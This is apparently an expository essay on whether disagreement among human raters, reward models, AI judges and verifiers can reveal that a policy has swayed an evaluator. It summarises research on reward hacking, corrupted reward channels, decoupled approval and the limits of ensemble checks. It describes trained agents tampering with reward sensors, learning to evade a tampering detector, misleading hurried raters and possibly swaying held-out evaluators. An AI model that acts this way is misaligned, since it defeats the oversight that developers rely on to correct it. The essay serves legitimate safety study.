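# Cross-checking feedback sources: can disagreement reveal that an AI system has swayed one of its evaluators?

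## What it means to check one feedback source against another

Cross-checking feedback sources is a proposed safeguard for training AI systems. Two or more evaluators score the same output, and developers treat a disagreement between the scores as a warning that the output may have persuaded one evaluator to give it a higher score than it deserves. The warning's usefulness depends on how the evaluators fail, especially on whether they make mistakes on the same outputs.

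### The training loop

Language models first learn to continue text. Developers then train them further on judgments of their output. In each round, the system in training, called the *policy*, answers a batch of prompts. One or more *feedback sources* score the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort current practice by whether the scores come from people, other AI models or programs.

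Feedback can come from four kinds of source. A *human rater* reads an answer, or two answers side by side, and records a verdict. People are slow, so developers commonly train a *reward model* on such verdicts and use it to score answers in the raters' place. It gives each answer a number r. Under the usual formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. A *verifier* is a program that checks an output by rule, such as a test suite, an answer match or a proof checker. Several reward models scoring the same output form an *ensemble*, and several judges form a *panel*. An *aggregation rule* (mean, median, minimum, a veto, a penalty for disagreement) combines their scores into one.

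One question in *Multi-Reward Hacking* by Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) is what remainder 46^925 leaves when divided by 21. The answer is 4. Suppose a policy writes a page of neat modular arithmetic, cites Euler's theorem, makes a mistake near the end and confidently gives the remainder as 14. A rater who has three minutes recognises the method and approves the response. An AI judge might approve or reject it. An answer checker compares the final number with the stored answer, 4, and rejects the response.

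### Reward hacking and overoptimization

None of these sources measures quality perfectly, and training optimizes whatever they do measure. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its score while getting worse at the job the score stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one is constant. Real training explores far fewer policies, so the theorem shows that hacking is possible for nearly any useful score but does not establish how soon it will occur.

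Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how soon. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the truth, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized a policy against the small ones. One of their two methods was *best-of-K*, a very simple form of optimization: draw K outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The true score followed

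R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the outputs away from those of the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-K the divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, which comes to about 0.2 for K = 2 and 5.9 for K = 1,000. The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and comes down again, while the small model's own score continues upward. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the training score keeps rising and true quality stalls or falls.

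More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain means raising that number to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

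During training, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the policy has passed its peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real improvement and growing exploitation of the scorer's errors as happening at the same time. The policy peaked at step 200 when trained with a weak AI judge that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, but was still improving at the last checkpoint when trained with a judge that agreed on 92%.

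### Noisy, biased and swayed sources

Write a source's score for an output y as s(y) = q(y) + e(y), quality plus error.

A *noisy* source makes errors that vary from one rating to the next and average zero for every output. A tired rater who sometimes passes the 14 and sometimes fails a correct 4 is noisy. Averaging m independent ratings reduces the error variance to 1/m of that of a single rating. Noise still makes selection less effective, because best-of-K favours outputs with lucky scores. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score at the rate Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality. The rate is never negative, so this kind of noise cannot produce the falling half of the curve. Their own curves did fall, which they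 attribute to noise with more extreme values or to some other failure. Aouad and colleagues prove that random errors in the preference labels change the constant in their lower bound but not the form of their law.

A *biased* source errs in a consistent direction, and did so before training began. Repeating the ratings does not remove this error, but an audit of ordinary outputs can find it.

A *swayed* source scores an output higher than its quality warrants because of features that training, or the system itself, selected for their effect on that source. The outputs it scores have changed, but the source itself may not have (a reward model's weights are often frozen). Its error might average close to zero on the starting policy's answers but be large on the answers that training has come to favour. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) make a similar distinction in *Reinforcement Learning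 with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They note that most learning methods allow for a noisy reward, but that a corrupted reward is harder to handle because it may not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward.

A single verdict therefore does not show sway. If the rater passes a confidently worded answer of 14 from an untrained model, the rater was careless or likes confident prose. The same verdict counts as sway once training has made confident prose more common *because* raters pass it.

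Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show the step from bias to sway in some detail. They trained a small model on maths problems with an AI judge as the only reward. Some judges of this type accept junk: one passed a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the bare words "Thought process:" on 61%. That is a bias, and on its own it did nothing. The untouched policy produced junk of any of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in control runs it never learned to exploit the judge. So the researchers mixed junk answers into an earlier round of training, at different doses, and computed each pattern's *exposure*:

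exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a junk answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. The evidence comes from one model of 1.5 billion parameters with planted patterns, so we can infer little from it about how often sway arises unaided. It does show that sway requires only that the policy stumble on a flaw and that the source reward it.

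An AI system can sway an evaluator without any intent to do so. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that hurried raters approved more wrong answers after a standard training run. They call this effect unintended because the training wasn't designed to produce it.

A more capable system could also sway an evaluator on purpose. Everitt and colleagues listed a deceived or improperly influenced supervisor among the ways a reward goes wrong. In a survey that summarizes other people's experiments, Wang and colleagues describe models that, after training on shortcuts, come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Whether the influence is accidental or deliberate could matter a lot for a cross-check. Blind selection responds only to the scores it receives, so it puts no direct pressure on a *held-out source*, which developers use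 to check the result and never as a training signal. The policy may still hit a flaw that the held-out source shares with the others. But a system with a model of its evaluators could try to sway the held-out source too.

### Why correcting the reward may not be enough

One could reply that developers can fix a flawed reward when they notice it drifting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes this point for simple systems. If an advertising system has a broken feedback loop, it gives bad results, engineers replace it, and the company loses some revenue.

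Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the reply. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the system's objective. Under certain conditions, optimizing any such incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off if the objective stays fixed. Things can keep improving if the person checks the world at regular intervals and rewrites the objective around whatever matters most then, provided that the system moves slowly, wastes nothing and does not obstruct the rewriting. The model assumes that the person sees the true state of the world at every check.

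Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested something close to this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Overoptimization shrank, but a small amount persisted in every variant they tried. However, the comparisons came from a fixed reward model that served as ground truth, so the labeller was correct by definition, however the policy changed.

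The reply assumes that the correcting feedback is not itself swayed. If that feedback comes from the hurried rater, the repair can reinforce the error. The rater passes the 14, the verdict joins the next batch of training data, and the new reward model learns to reward what the old one rewarded. Cross-checking is meant to supply correction from a source that the policy has not swayed.

### The cross-check argument

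The idea is at least ten years old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested combining several rewards by taking their average, minimum or a quantile, because a combination may be harder to hack. It also warned that some bad behaviour might affect all the rewards in a correlated way. The argument needs five premises.

1. The sources err differently. Haste is the rater's weakness; the answer checker never tires, but it looks at nothing except the final number.
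2. An output that sways one source usually leaves another unmoved. Confident prose does nothing to a comparison between 14 and a stored 4.
3. The sway therefore appears as disagreement: the rater passes the answer and the checker fails it.
4. Someone, or some rule, can tell this disagreement from the ordinary kind.
5. The check still works once training responds to it.

The first two premises are easy to confuse. Premise 1 concerns ordinary outputs, and developers can test it by counting how often sources err together. If two judges each err on 10% of items, both err on 1% of items when their errors are independent, and on 10% when they always err together. The share of items on which every judge errs is the *all-wrong rate*. A related measure, the *effective number of sources*, is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use, so ten judges that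 always err together count as one. Premise 2 concerns outputs that training has selected, so good results on ordinary outputs do not establish premise 2. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for instance, an automatic stand-in gave the scores during training in place of the human raters, and the sway carried over to the raters.

Premise 4 is harder to establish than it looks because honest sources often disagree. In the same study, two people's ratings of the same program correlated at only 0.63. Verifiers also make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with a blind hand audit of 200 answers, and the two differed on five. In all five, the checker rejected a correct answer because the policy had not put it in the required box. So when a rater passes an answer that the checker fails, the policy may have swayed the rater, or it may have left a correct answer outside the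 box. As for premise 5, a penalty for disagreement lowers the reward for swaying one source, but an output that sways both avoids the penalty.

With two sources the possible cases fit in a small table.

| Case | Answer | Hurried rater | Answer checker | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4 (correct) | pass | pass | agreement |
| Both right | 14 (wrong) | fail | fail | agreement |
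| Rater swayed | 14 (wrong) | pass | fail | disagreement |
| Both swayed | 14 (wrong) | pass | pass | agreement |

The check misses the case in the last row because its scores match those in the first. That case requires a flawed checker, which is easy to build. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment with a verifier that checks only the last pair in the answer, so correct answers and hacks earn the same reward. Similarly, a checker that compared only final digits would accept 14 when the correct answer is 4, and training would then favour wrong answers that end in the right digit.

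*Shared error* is the part of an error that all sources make together on the same output, and *source-specific error* is the remainder, which belongs to one source. Only source-specific error can show up as disagreement, and no aggregation rule can recover the shared part from the scores alone. Telling the last row from the first requires either a *gold label* or a held-out source that would not also have passed the 14. A gold label is an expensive judgment, such as an expert's careful review, that an audit treats as the truth.

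## Guarantees when only some sources can be corrupted

The case for cross-checking is strongest when only a limited number of sources can go wrong at once. Under such a limit, some kinds of agreement are provably trustworthy, and most of the proofs are counting arguments.

### Counting corrupt sources

Suppose that n sources each pass or fail an answer. An honest source always gives the correct verdict. A *corrupt* source may give any verdict, for any reason, such as being swayed by the AI system or having a broken sensor. Corrupt sources may also coordinate. We know that at most q sources are corrupt, but not which ones.

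If at most q sources are corrupt, any q + 1 sources include at least one honest one, so a verdict they all share is correct. Honest sources never differ, so any disagreement means at least one source is corrupt. So q + 1 sources are enough to detect corruption. Always recovering the correct verdict takes 2q + 1 sources, so that the honest ones are a majority. With only 2q, the q corrupt sources can all oppose the q honest ones, and the scores look the same whichever half is honest.

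| Sources | Limit q | Split | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2–0 | The verdict is correct |
| 2 | 1 | 1–1 | One source is corrupt, but the scores do not show which |
| 3 | 1 | 2–1 | The two are right and the third is corrupt |
| 3 | 2 | 2–1 | Someone is corrupt, and either side could be right |
| 5 | 2 | 3–2 | The three are right and the other two are corrupt |
| 5 | 3 | 3–2 | Someone is corrupt, and either side could be right |
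| 5 | 3 | 4–1 | The four are right and the fifth is corrupt |

When the hurried rater passes the answer 14 and the answer checker fails it, we are in the second row. Adding an AI judge would show which of them is right, provided that at most one of the three is corrupt. If two might be corrupt, the same 2–1 split would not show this. The conclusion therefore depends on q, the maximum number of corrupt sources, as well as on the scores. Real sources also make ordinary mistakes, so a disagreement may prove only that at least one of them is wrong, not that it is corrupt.

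### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues built a theory of learning agents around this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. They then split the reward in two. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent sees only

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The observed reward there is 1, whatever the true reward is. They score an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

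Their first theorem is negative. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image:

1. Take a world with true rewards Ṙ between 0 and 1 and corruption C.
2. Build a second world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ and the corruption first flips the reward back and then applies C. Every reading is the same as in the first world.
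3. An agent that sees the same readings behaves the same way. If it earns G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The agent's regret is M − G there. In the mirror world the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
5. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. That difference is also the largest regret any policy could suffer in the first world, and the theorem follows from choosing the world where it is greatest.

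The robot might do badly by standing in the shower, if the shower reading is false, or by baking cakes, if the cake reading is false. Its observations give it no reason to think either possibility is more likely than the other.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also assume that the designers have made some states safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these assumptions still don't guarantee good performance. The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives a reading that contradicts an inflated one. They construct worlds with at most two corrupt states in which an agent loses, on average, 1 − 1/N of a point per step, where N is the number of risky states and the maximum reward is 1. An agent that simply maximizes the observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the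 true reward both suffer this loss. Whichever state the Bayesian agent comes to prefer, some other world in the class produces identical readings and gives that state the lowest true reward.

Randomization recovers part of the loss without a second source. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the highest. If high rewards are common and only 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In a small grid world with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard learner ended with a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with wide variation between runs. With a single good tile, the best of them reached only 0.38. This method also relies on a limit, in this case on the share of high-scoring states that are corrupt.

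### Checking a state from somewhere else

The paper's main remedy is *decoupled feedback*. An agent in state s receives a reading about some other state s′, which the environment picks at random. For example, the robot in the kitchen can ask a person whether showering is worth anything. Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the reading, and the agent can compare what it learns about the shower from several places.

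Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same report from both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Without it, the agent gets a report from each state only about that state, again 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt under each hypothesis about the true rewards.

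| True rewards (first, second) | Corrupt states required, decoupled | Corrupt states required, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | both | the second |
| 1, 1 | both | the first |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the decoupled agent can eliminate every row except the first, while the ordinary agent can eliminate only the last row.

Under their general result, Theorem 19, an agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe that state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Otherwise the majority is correct, for the reason we saw with 2q + 1 sources. The rest of the proof shows that an agent wandering at random will eventually collect every needed reading. The upper bound on the number of steps this takes is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³,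 where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the expected time needed to travel between the two most distant states. Ten states, two actions and D = 5 give about 20 million steps. The bound is surely loose, and the theorem is better read as a statement about what the agent can learn from the data than about how fast it can learn it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when there is no corruption. Learning from a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, since an action mostly gives information about nearby states. Occasional careful evaluations can meet it, because a supervisor can do them in the lab, where the designers have secured the channel. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest.

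### Rating an action other than the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a training method. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

For example, suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates work at 1 and tampering at 0, but whenever the agent tampers, the next rating it reads goes up by 10. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the agent is tampering half the time no matter which action it asks about, so both actions gain an average of 5. Work then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, which preserves the one-point difference in the supervisor's ratings.

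The general proof takes one line. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's rating of the queried action k, c the corruption caused by the action taken, and ∇log π(k) the direction in which training moves the policy to make k more likely. Because the two actions are independent,

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)],

and the last factor is always zero. The corruption has no effect on the average update.

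The experiments used a simulated 3D room in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor conveys the feedback value, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
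| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% is mostly accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks disturbed them just as often. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval already covers an action's long-term consequences, so these agents optimize one step at a time and have no reason to set up future tampering. They still tampered when a block happened to be on their way, and decoupling removed much of that tampering.

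The second row shows that a detector can fail once an agent trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. Once the network's output became part of the reward, the agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

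These results come from two training runs per method, and the "supervisor" was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was accurate by construction. The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. The paper considers this assumption too strong for many real settings and gives the exception of a self-aggrandizing action, which raises its own rating. A persuasive answer is such an action, because its confident prose raises its own score but not the score of a different answer that the rater reads next. Decoupled approval could therefore protect against a coding agent that edits its test suite, but I don't expect it to help with text that misleads its reader.

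### Alarms that need no answer key

Counting arguments can also expose a bad grader when nobody knows the correct answers. If two graders disagree about which tasks a model completed correctly, at least one of them has made a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalizes this to weaker requirements, such as "each grader is right more than half the time on every type of item". The method raises an alarm only if no possible answer key would let all the graders meet the requirement, so in principle it has no false positives.

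The worked example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbot answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. One grader chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. Suppose that both graders must be right on more than a share x of the items of each type. A grader cannot be right about more ties than it declares, and the second grader declared three, so the answer key must contain fewer than 3/x ties. By the same reasoning, the lower counts for the other two types limit the key to fewer than 4/x wins for the first answer and fewer than 10/x for the second. The key has 25 items in total, so 17/x must exceed 25, and x must be below 0.68. If x is set at 0.68 or higher, at least one grader has failed the requirement, whatever the correct answers are.

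A longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), puts the trigger for these counts at 46%, which appears to be a mistake. If the key held 4 wins for the first answer, 16 for the second and 5 ties, both graders could be right on at least 60% of every type, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off. Yet judged by a vote of human experts, one grader was right on only 25% of the first-answer wins and the other on only 14% of the ties, so the logic misses a lot even when the graders disagree often.

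Corrada-Emmanuel states explicitly that an alarm based on consistency can never reveal that graders who agree are wrong. He compares it to a smoke alarm, which does not locate the fire. When graders disagree, the alarm does not identify which one failed, and the fault may lie in the test itself if the items have no correct answers. Human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time, so an alarm that required perfection from graders would sound constantly, even if the AI had swayed no one.

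### A small trusted set

One safe source is enough to settle a verdict, whatever the value of q. Developers can seldom use such a source for every output, so it matters how much a few trusted judgments can help when most of the data are suspect.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a data set in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. At α = 1/2, the adversary can copy the genuine data and shift the copy by a large amount, and no method can tell which half is genuine. However, fake points do little damage unless they differ a lot from the genuine ones, and then they form a separate cluster. An algorithm can therefore return a short list of roughly 1/α candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For an average, at least one candidate is within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α)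 of the true value, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data.

A few verified points are then enough to identify the right candidate, on the order of log m for m candidates and in some settings only one. The candidates may still be inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, which left a large error in the final answer, and that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data had remained open.

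*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives the corresponding result for human raters. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection using raters, most of whom may be dishonest and may collude. The reliable raters, a fraction α of the total, roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one large cluster, and at most 1/α clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few random items and keeps the cluster that matches those ratings. Without them, a dishonest group could copy the reliable raters' behaviour with the items shuffled, and the manager could not tell the two groups apart.

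The number of ratings that the manager must supply does not grow with the number of raters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items to keep and ε the tolerated loss of quality. Keeping the top 10% with a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 1,000 ratings. Each rater must supply many more, 1/(βα³ε⁴) on the same terms, where α is the share of raters who are reliable. If half are reliable, that is about 800,000 ratings per rater in the same example. This makes the theorem hard to apply in practice, though Steinhardt and colleagues say that the bound is probably not optimal.

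Both results require some fraction of the data to be genuine. Charikar and colleagues note that untrusted data cannot reduce the amount of trusted data required if we assume nothing about it. The result for raters also assumes that the reliable ones make independent errors. An output that sways many otherwise reliable raters violates that assumption by making their errors coincide. The manager's ratings, which serve as gold labels here, would expose the error only on the items the manager checks.

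### Where the limit comes from

These proofs all take q as given. An agent cannot determine q from the scores alone because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, it cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

Their justification for the limit applies only to sensors. Whether a sensor is faulty depends on where the agent is, not on what is being evaluated, so it is plausible that designers can secure some locations and that sensors work properly in most others. For irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations, they write that the problem is "likely better analysed under different assumptions". They also leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can influence the corruption.

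Sway fits the sensor model poorly because a rater's error depends on the output being rated. The same rater can be right about a plain answer of 4 and wrong about a polished page that ends in 14. The majority argument still works if we count separately for each output and require that at most q sources be wrong about any one of them. But this must hold for every output the policy might produce, including the unusual ones that training reinforces because they score well.

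Even random failures fairly often corrupt more sources than a small limit allows. *RoPoLL* (2026), which compares rules for combining the scores of three AI judges, simulates failure by corrupting individual scores at rates of up to 50%. If such corruptions are independent, two or more of the three scores are corrupted on 2.8% of items at a 10% rate and on 21.6% at a 30% rate.

There is good reason, though, to expect AI judges to fail together. A classical result in fault-tolerant computing is that 3f + 1 machines can withstand f faulty ones. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that applying this result to language models that check one another's work is unsafe, because models from one family can fail identically through a shared bias in their training data or a weakness in the prompt. Models from different families may still share training sources. As the title of *Nine Judges, Two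 Effective Votes* (2026) indicates, a panel of nine judges can amount to only two effective votes. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses judges that overlook the same corrupted factual claims, and sends high-risk approvals to a separate check against evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

When more sources are corrupted than the limit allows, majority voting can lead a developer to distrust a reliable source as well as miss the error. Suppose the page of confident arithmetic sways both the hurried rater and the AI judge, while the answer checker correctly rejects 14. A developer who assumes that at most one of the three is corrupt will accept 14 and conclude that the checker is broken.

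## Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that every source shares

A developer who cannot assume a limit on the number of corrupt sources has only the scores as evidence, and simple algebra shows how much the developer can learn from them.

### Shared and source-specific error

Suppose that J sources score an answer y. Source j gives it the score

s_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y),

where q(y) is the answer's quality, c(y) is the shared error and u_j(y) is the error specific to source j. If every source gives two extra points for confident prose, those points belong to c. If only the hurried rater does, they belong to the rater's u. Both kinds of error vary from answer to answer, and we take them to average zero over the policy's ordinary answers to a question.

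Averaging the J scores leaves q and c unchanged but partly cancels the source-specific errors. We can measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes q and c, which all the scores share, so disagreement depends only on the source-specific errors.

Let σ² be the variance of each source's total error, c + u_j, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two sources. At ρ = 0 the errors are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 1 the sources always make the same error. The variance of the sum of J errors contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

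σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

The average squared distance from a mean equals the average square minus the square of the mean. Expected disagreement is therefore σ² minus the variance above:

σ²((J − 1)/J)(1 − ρ).

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use these formulas to separate the error that survives averaging from the error that makes sources disagree. Their paper is a preprint, but anyone can check the formulas by hand. Here they are for two panels of four sources with σ² = 1:

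| | Independent panel (ρ = 0) | Correlated panel (ρ = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean error | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.75 | 0.26 |

The correlated panel's mean is about three times as risky, but its members disagree only about a third as much. A developer who preferred the panel whose members agreed more would pick the worse one. The mean's risk and the members' disagreement always add up to σ², so one rises as the other falls.

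The comparison assumes that σ² is the same for both panels. If a hard question doubles σ² while ρ stays at 0, the variance of the mean error rises to 0.5 and expected disagreement rises to 1.5. Disagreement is then a reasonable sign of larger error. It is misleading when the proportion of shared error changes, and training could well change that proportion because it reinforces whatever raises the combined score.

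Harmless differences can also cause disagreement. Suppose one of the four sources marks every answer to a certain question two points lower than the others. Disagreement rises by 0.75, as much as the independent panel's entire expected disagreement, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting all sources on a common overall scale does not remove strictness on particular questions.

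### The identification limit

Suppose that four sources each give the plain answer of 4 a score of six and the polished answer of 14 a score of eight. They would give the same scores whether the polished answer deserves an eight or deserves a three and every source overrates it by five points.

The general proof takes two lines:

1. Choose any quantity h(y), which may differ from answer to answer. Add it to the quality q(y) and subtract it from every source's error e_j(y).
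2. Each score becomes (q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j, which is what it was before.

The shared error has changed by h, but every score is the same, so anything computed from the scores alone is also the same. This includes a mean, a minimum, a disagreement penalty or the output of a neural network that takes the scores as input. Adding more sources does not help, because h cancels in each of them, and neither does adding more answers, because we can choose h for all of them in advance. Afrin and Shihab call this the identification limit. Their version also requires h to average zero over the ordinary answers, so that the errors still average zero over them. Everitt and colleagues use a similar construction in their mirror worlds.

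The more direct of the two ways around this limit is to compare the scores with an outside reference. If an expert establishes that the polished answer deserves a three, subtracting three from each score reveals the error of five, including the part that all four sources share. Any mistake in the reference will look like an error common to every source, so the reference needs checking too.

The alternative is to assume some structure, such as the earlier limit q on corrupt sources. CARE, a statistical model, instead treats scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden influences common to several sources. It can separate the two without gold labels if its assumptions about how they combine are correct.

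Suppose all four sources score long answers higher. A developer who assumes that length has nothing to do with quality can subtract its effect from the scores. But if the long answers are better because they are more complete, the subtraction removes credit they deserve. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so the corrected result depends entirely on the developer's assumption.

CARE did no better than the plain mean in the one small comparison that Afrin and Shihab ran. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths questions. CARE's combined score picked a correct answer for 11 questions, and the plain mean did so for 12. The model that wrote the answers was rarely right, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage.

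### What a search does with the error

So far the answers have been ordinary ones. Best-of-K keeps the answer with the highest mean score, and a high score is partly the result of a favourable error. The winner's *overstatement* is its mean score minus its quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that, once we set aside any general leniency of the panel on the question, the expected overstatement is at most

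√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v bounds the variance of the mean error. The result needs an assumption about how rare large errors are. If z is the mean error of a random answer, then for every number λ the average of exp(λz) must not exceed exp(λ²v/2). A normally distributed error with variance v meets this condition exactly. Other errors meet it if their extreme values are sufficiently rare.

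The proof is a standard argument about maxima:

1. The winner's error is no greater than the largest of the K errors.
2. For positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of all K exponentials, whose average is at most K exp(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K).

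With normal errors and K = 32, the bound for a single source with the same σ² is 2.6. Adding three sources halves it to 1.3 in the independent panel but lowers it only to 2.3 in the correlated one.

These are upper limits, and the typical overstatement is smaller. Suppose quality is also normal, with a variance of 1, and the 32 answers are independent. The best of 32 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The expected overstatement is then 2.07v/√(1 + v), which is 0.46 for the independent panel and 1.16 for the correlated one. The search still improves quality with either panel, since the winner's expected quality is 1.85 with the independent panel and 1.57 with the correlated one, compared with 0 for a random answer.

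If the errors are normal and every pair of sources is equally correlated, this search does not change the expected disagreement, because the sources' distances from their mean are statistically independent of the mean. For the correlated panel, expected disagreement stays at 0.26 whether K is 1, 32 or a million, while the overstatement keeps growing. An alarm set to go off at unusually high disagreement would go off no more often for the winning answers than for ordinary ones.

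Using the variance as v can make the formula underestimate the largest error when errors are rare and large. Suppose the panel's mean error is close to zero on almost every answer but about 16 points on one answer in a thousand. Its variance is 0.25, the same as the independent panel's. With v = 0.25 and K = 1,000, the formula gives 1.9. But a search over 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one of the bad ones, so the expected largest error is about 10. The formula fails because the error violates its assumption about extreme values, and a valid v would have to be far larger than the variance. A developer who audited 100 random answers would have about a 90% chance of finding no bad ones.

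Loopholes can produce rare, large errors, as the junk answers in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues did, but cross-checking is also most useful against errors of this kind. The mean error of 16 could come from one source that scores an answer 64 points too high while the other three are right. The scores would then be far apart, and any sensible rule would detect the disagreement. If all four sources are instead 16 points too high, the mean is just as inflated but disagreement is zero. Whether the check works depends on which sources make the large errors, and a variance computed from ordinary answers does not show that.

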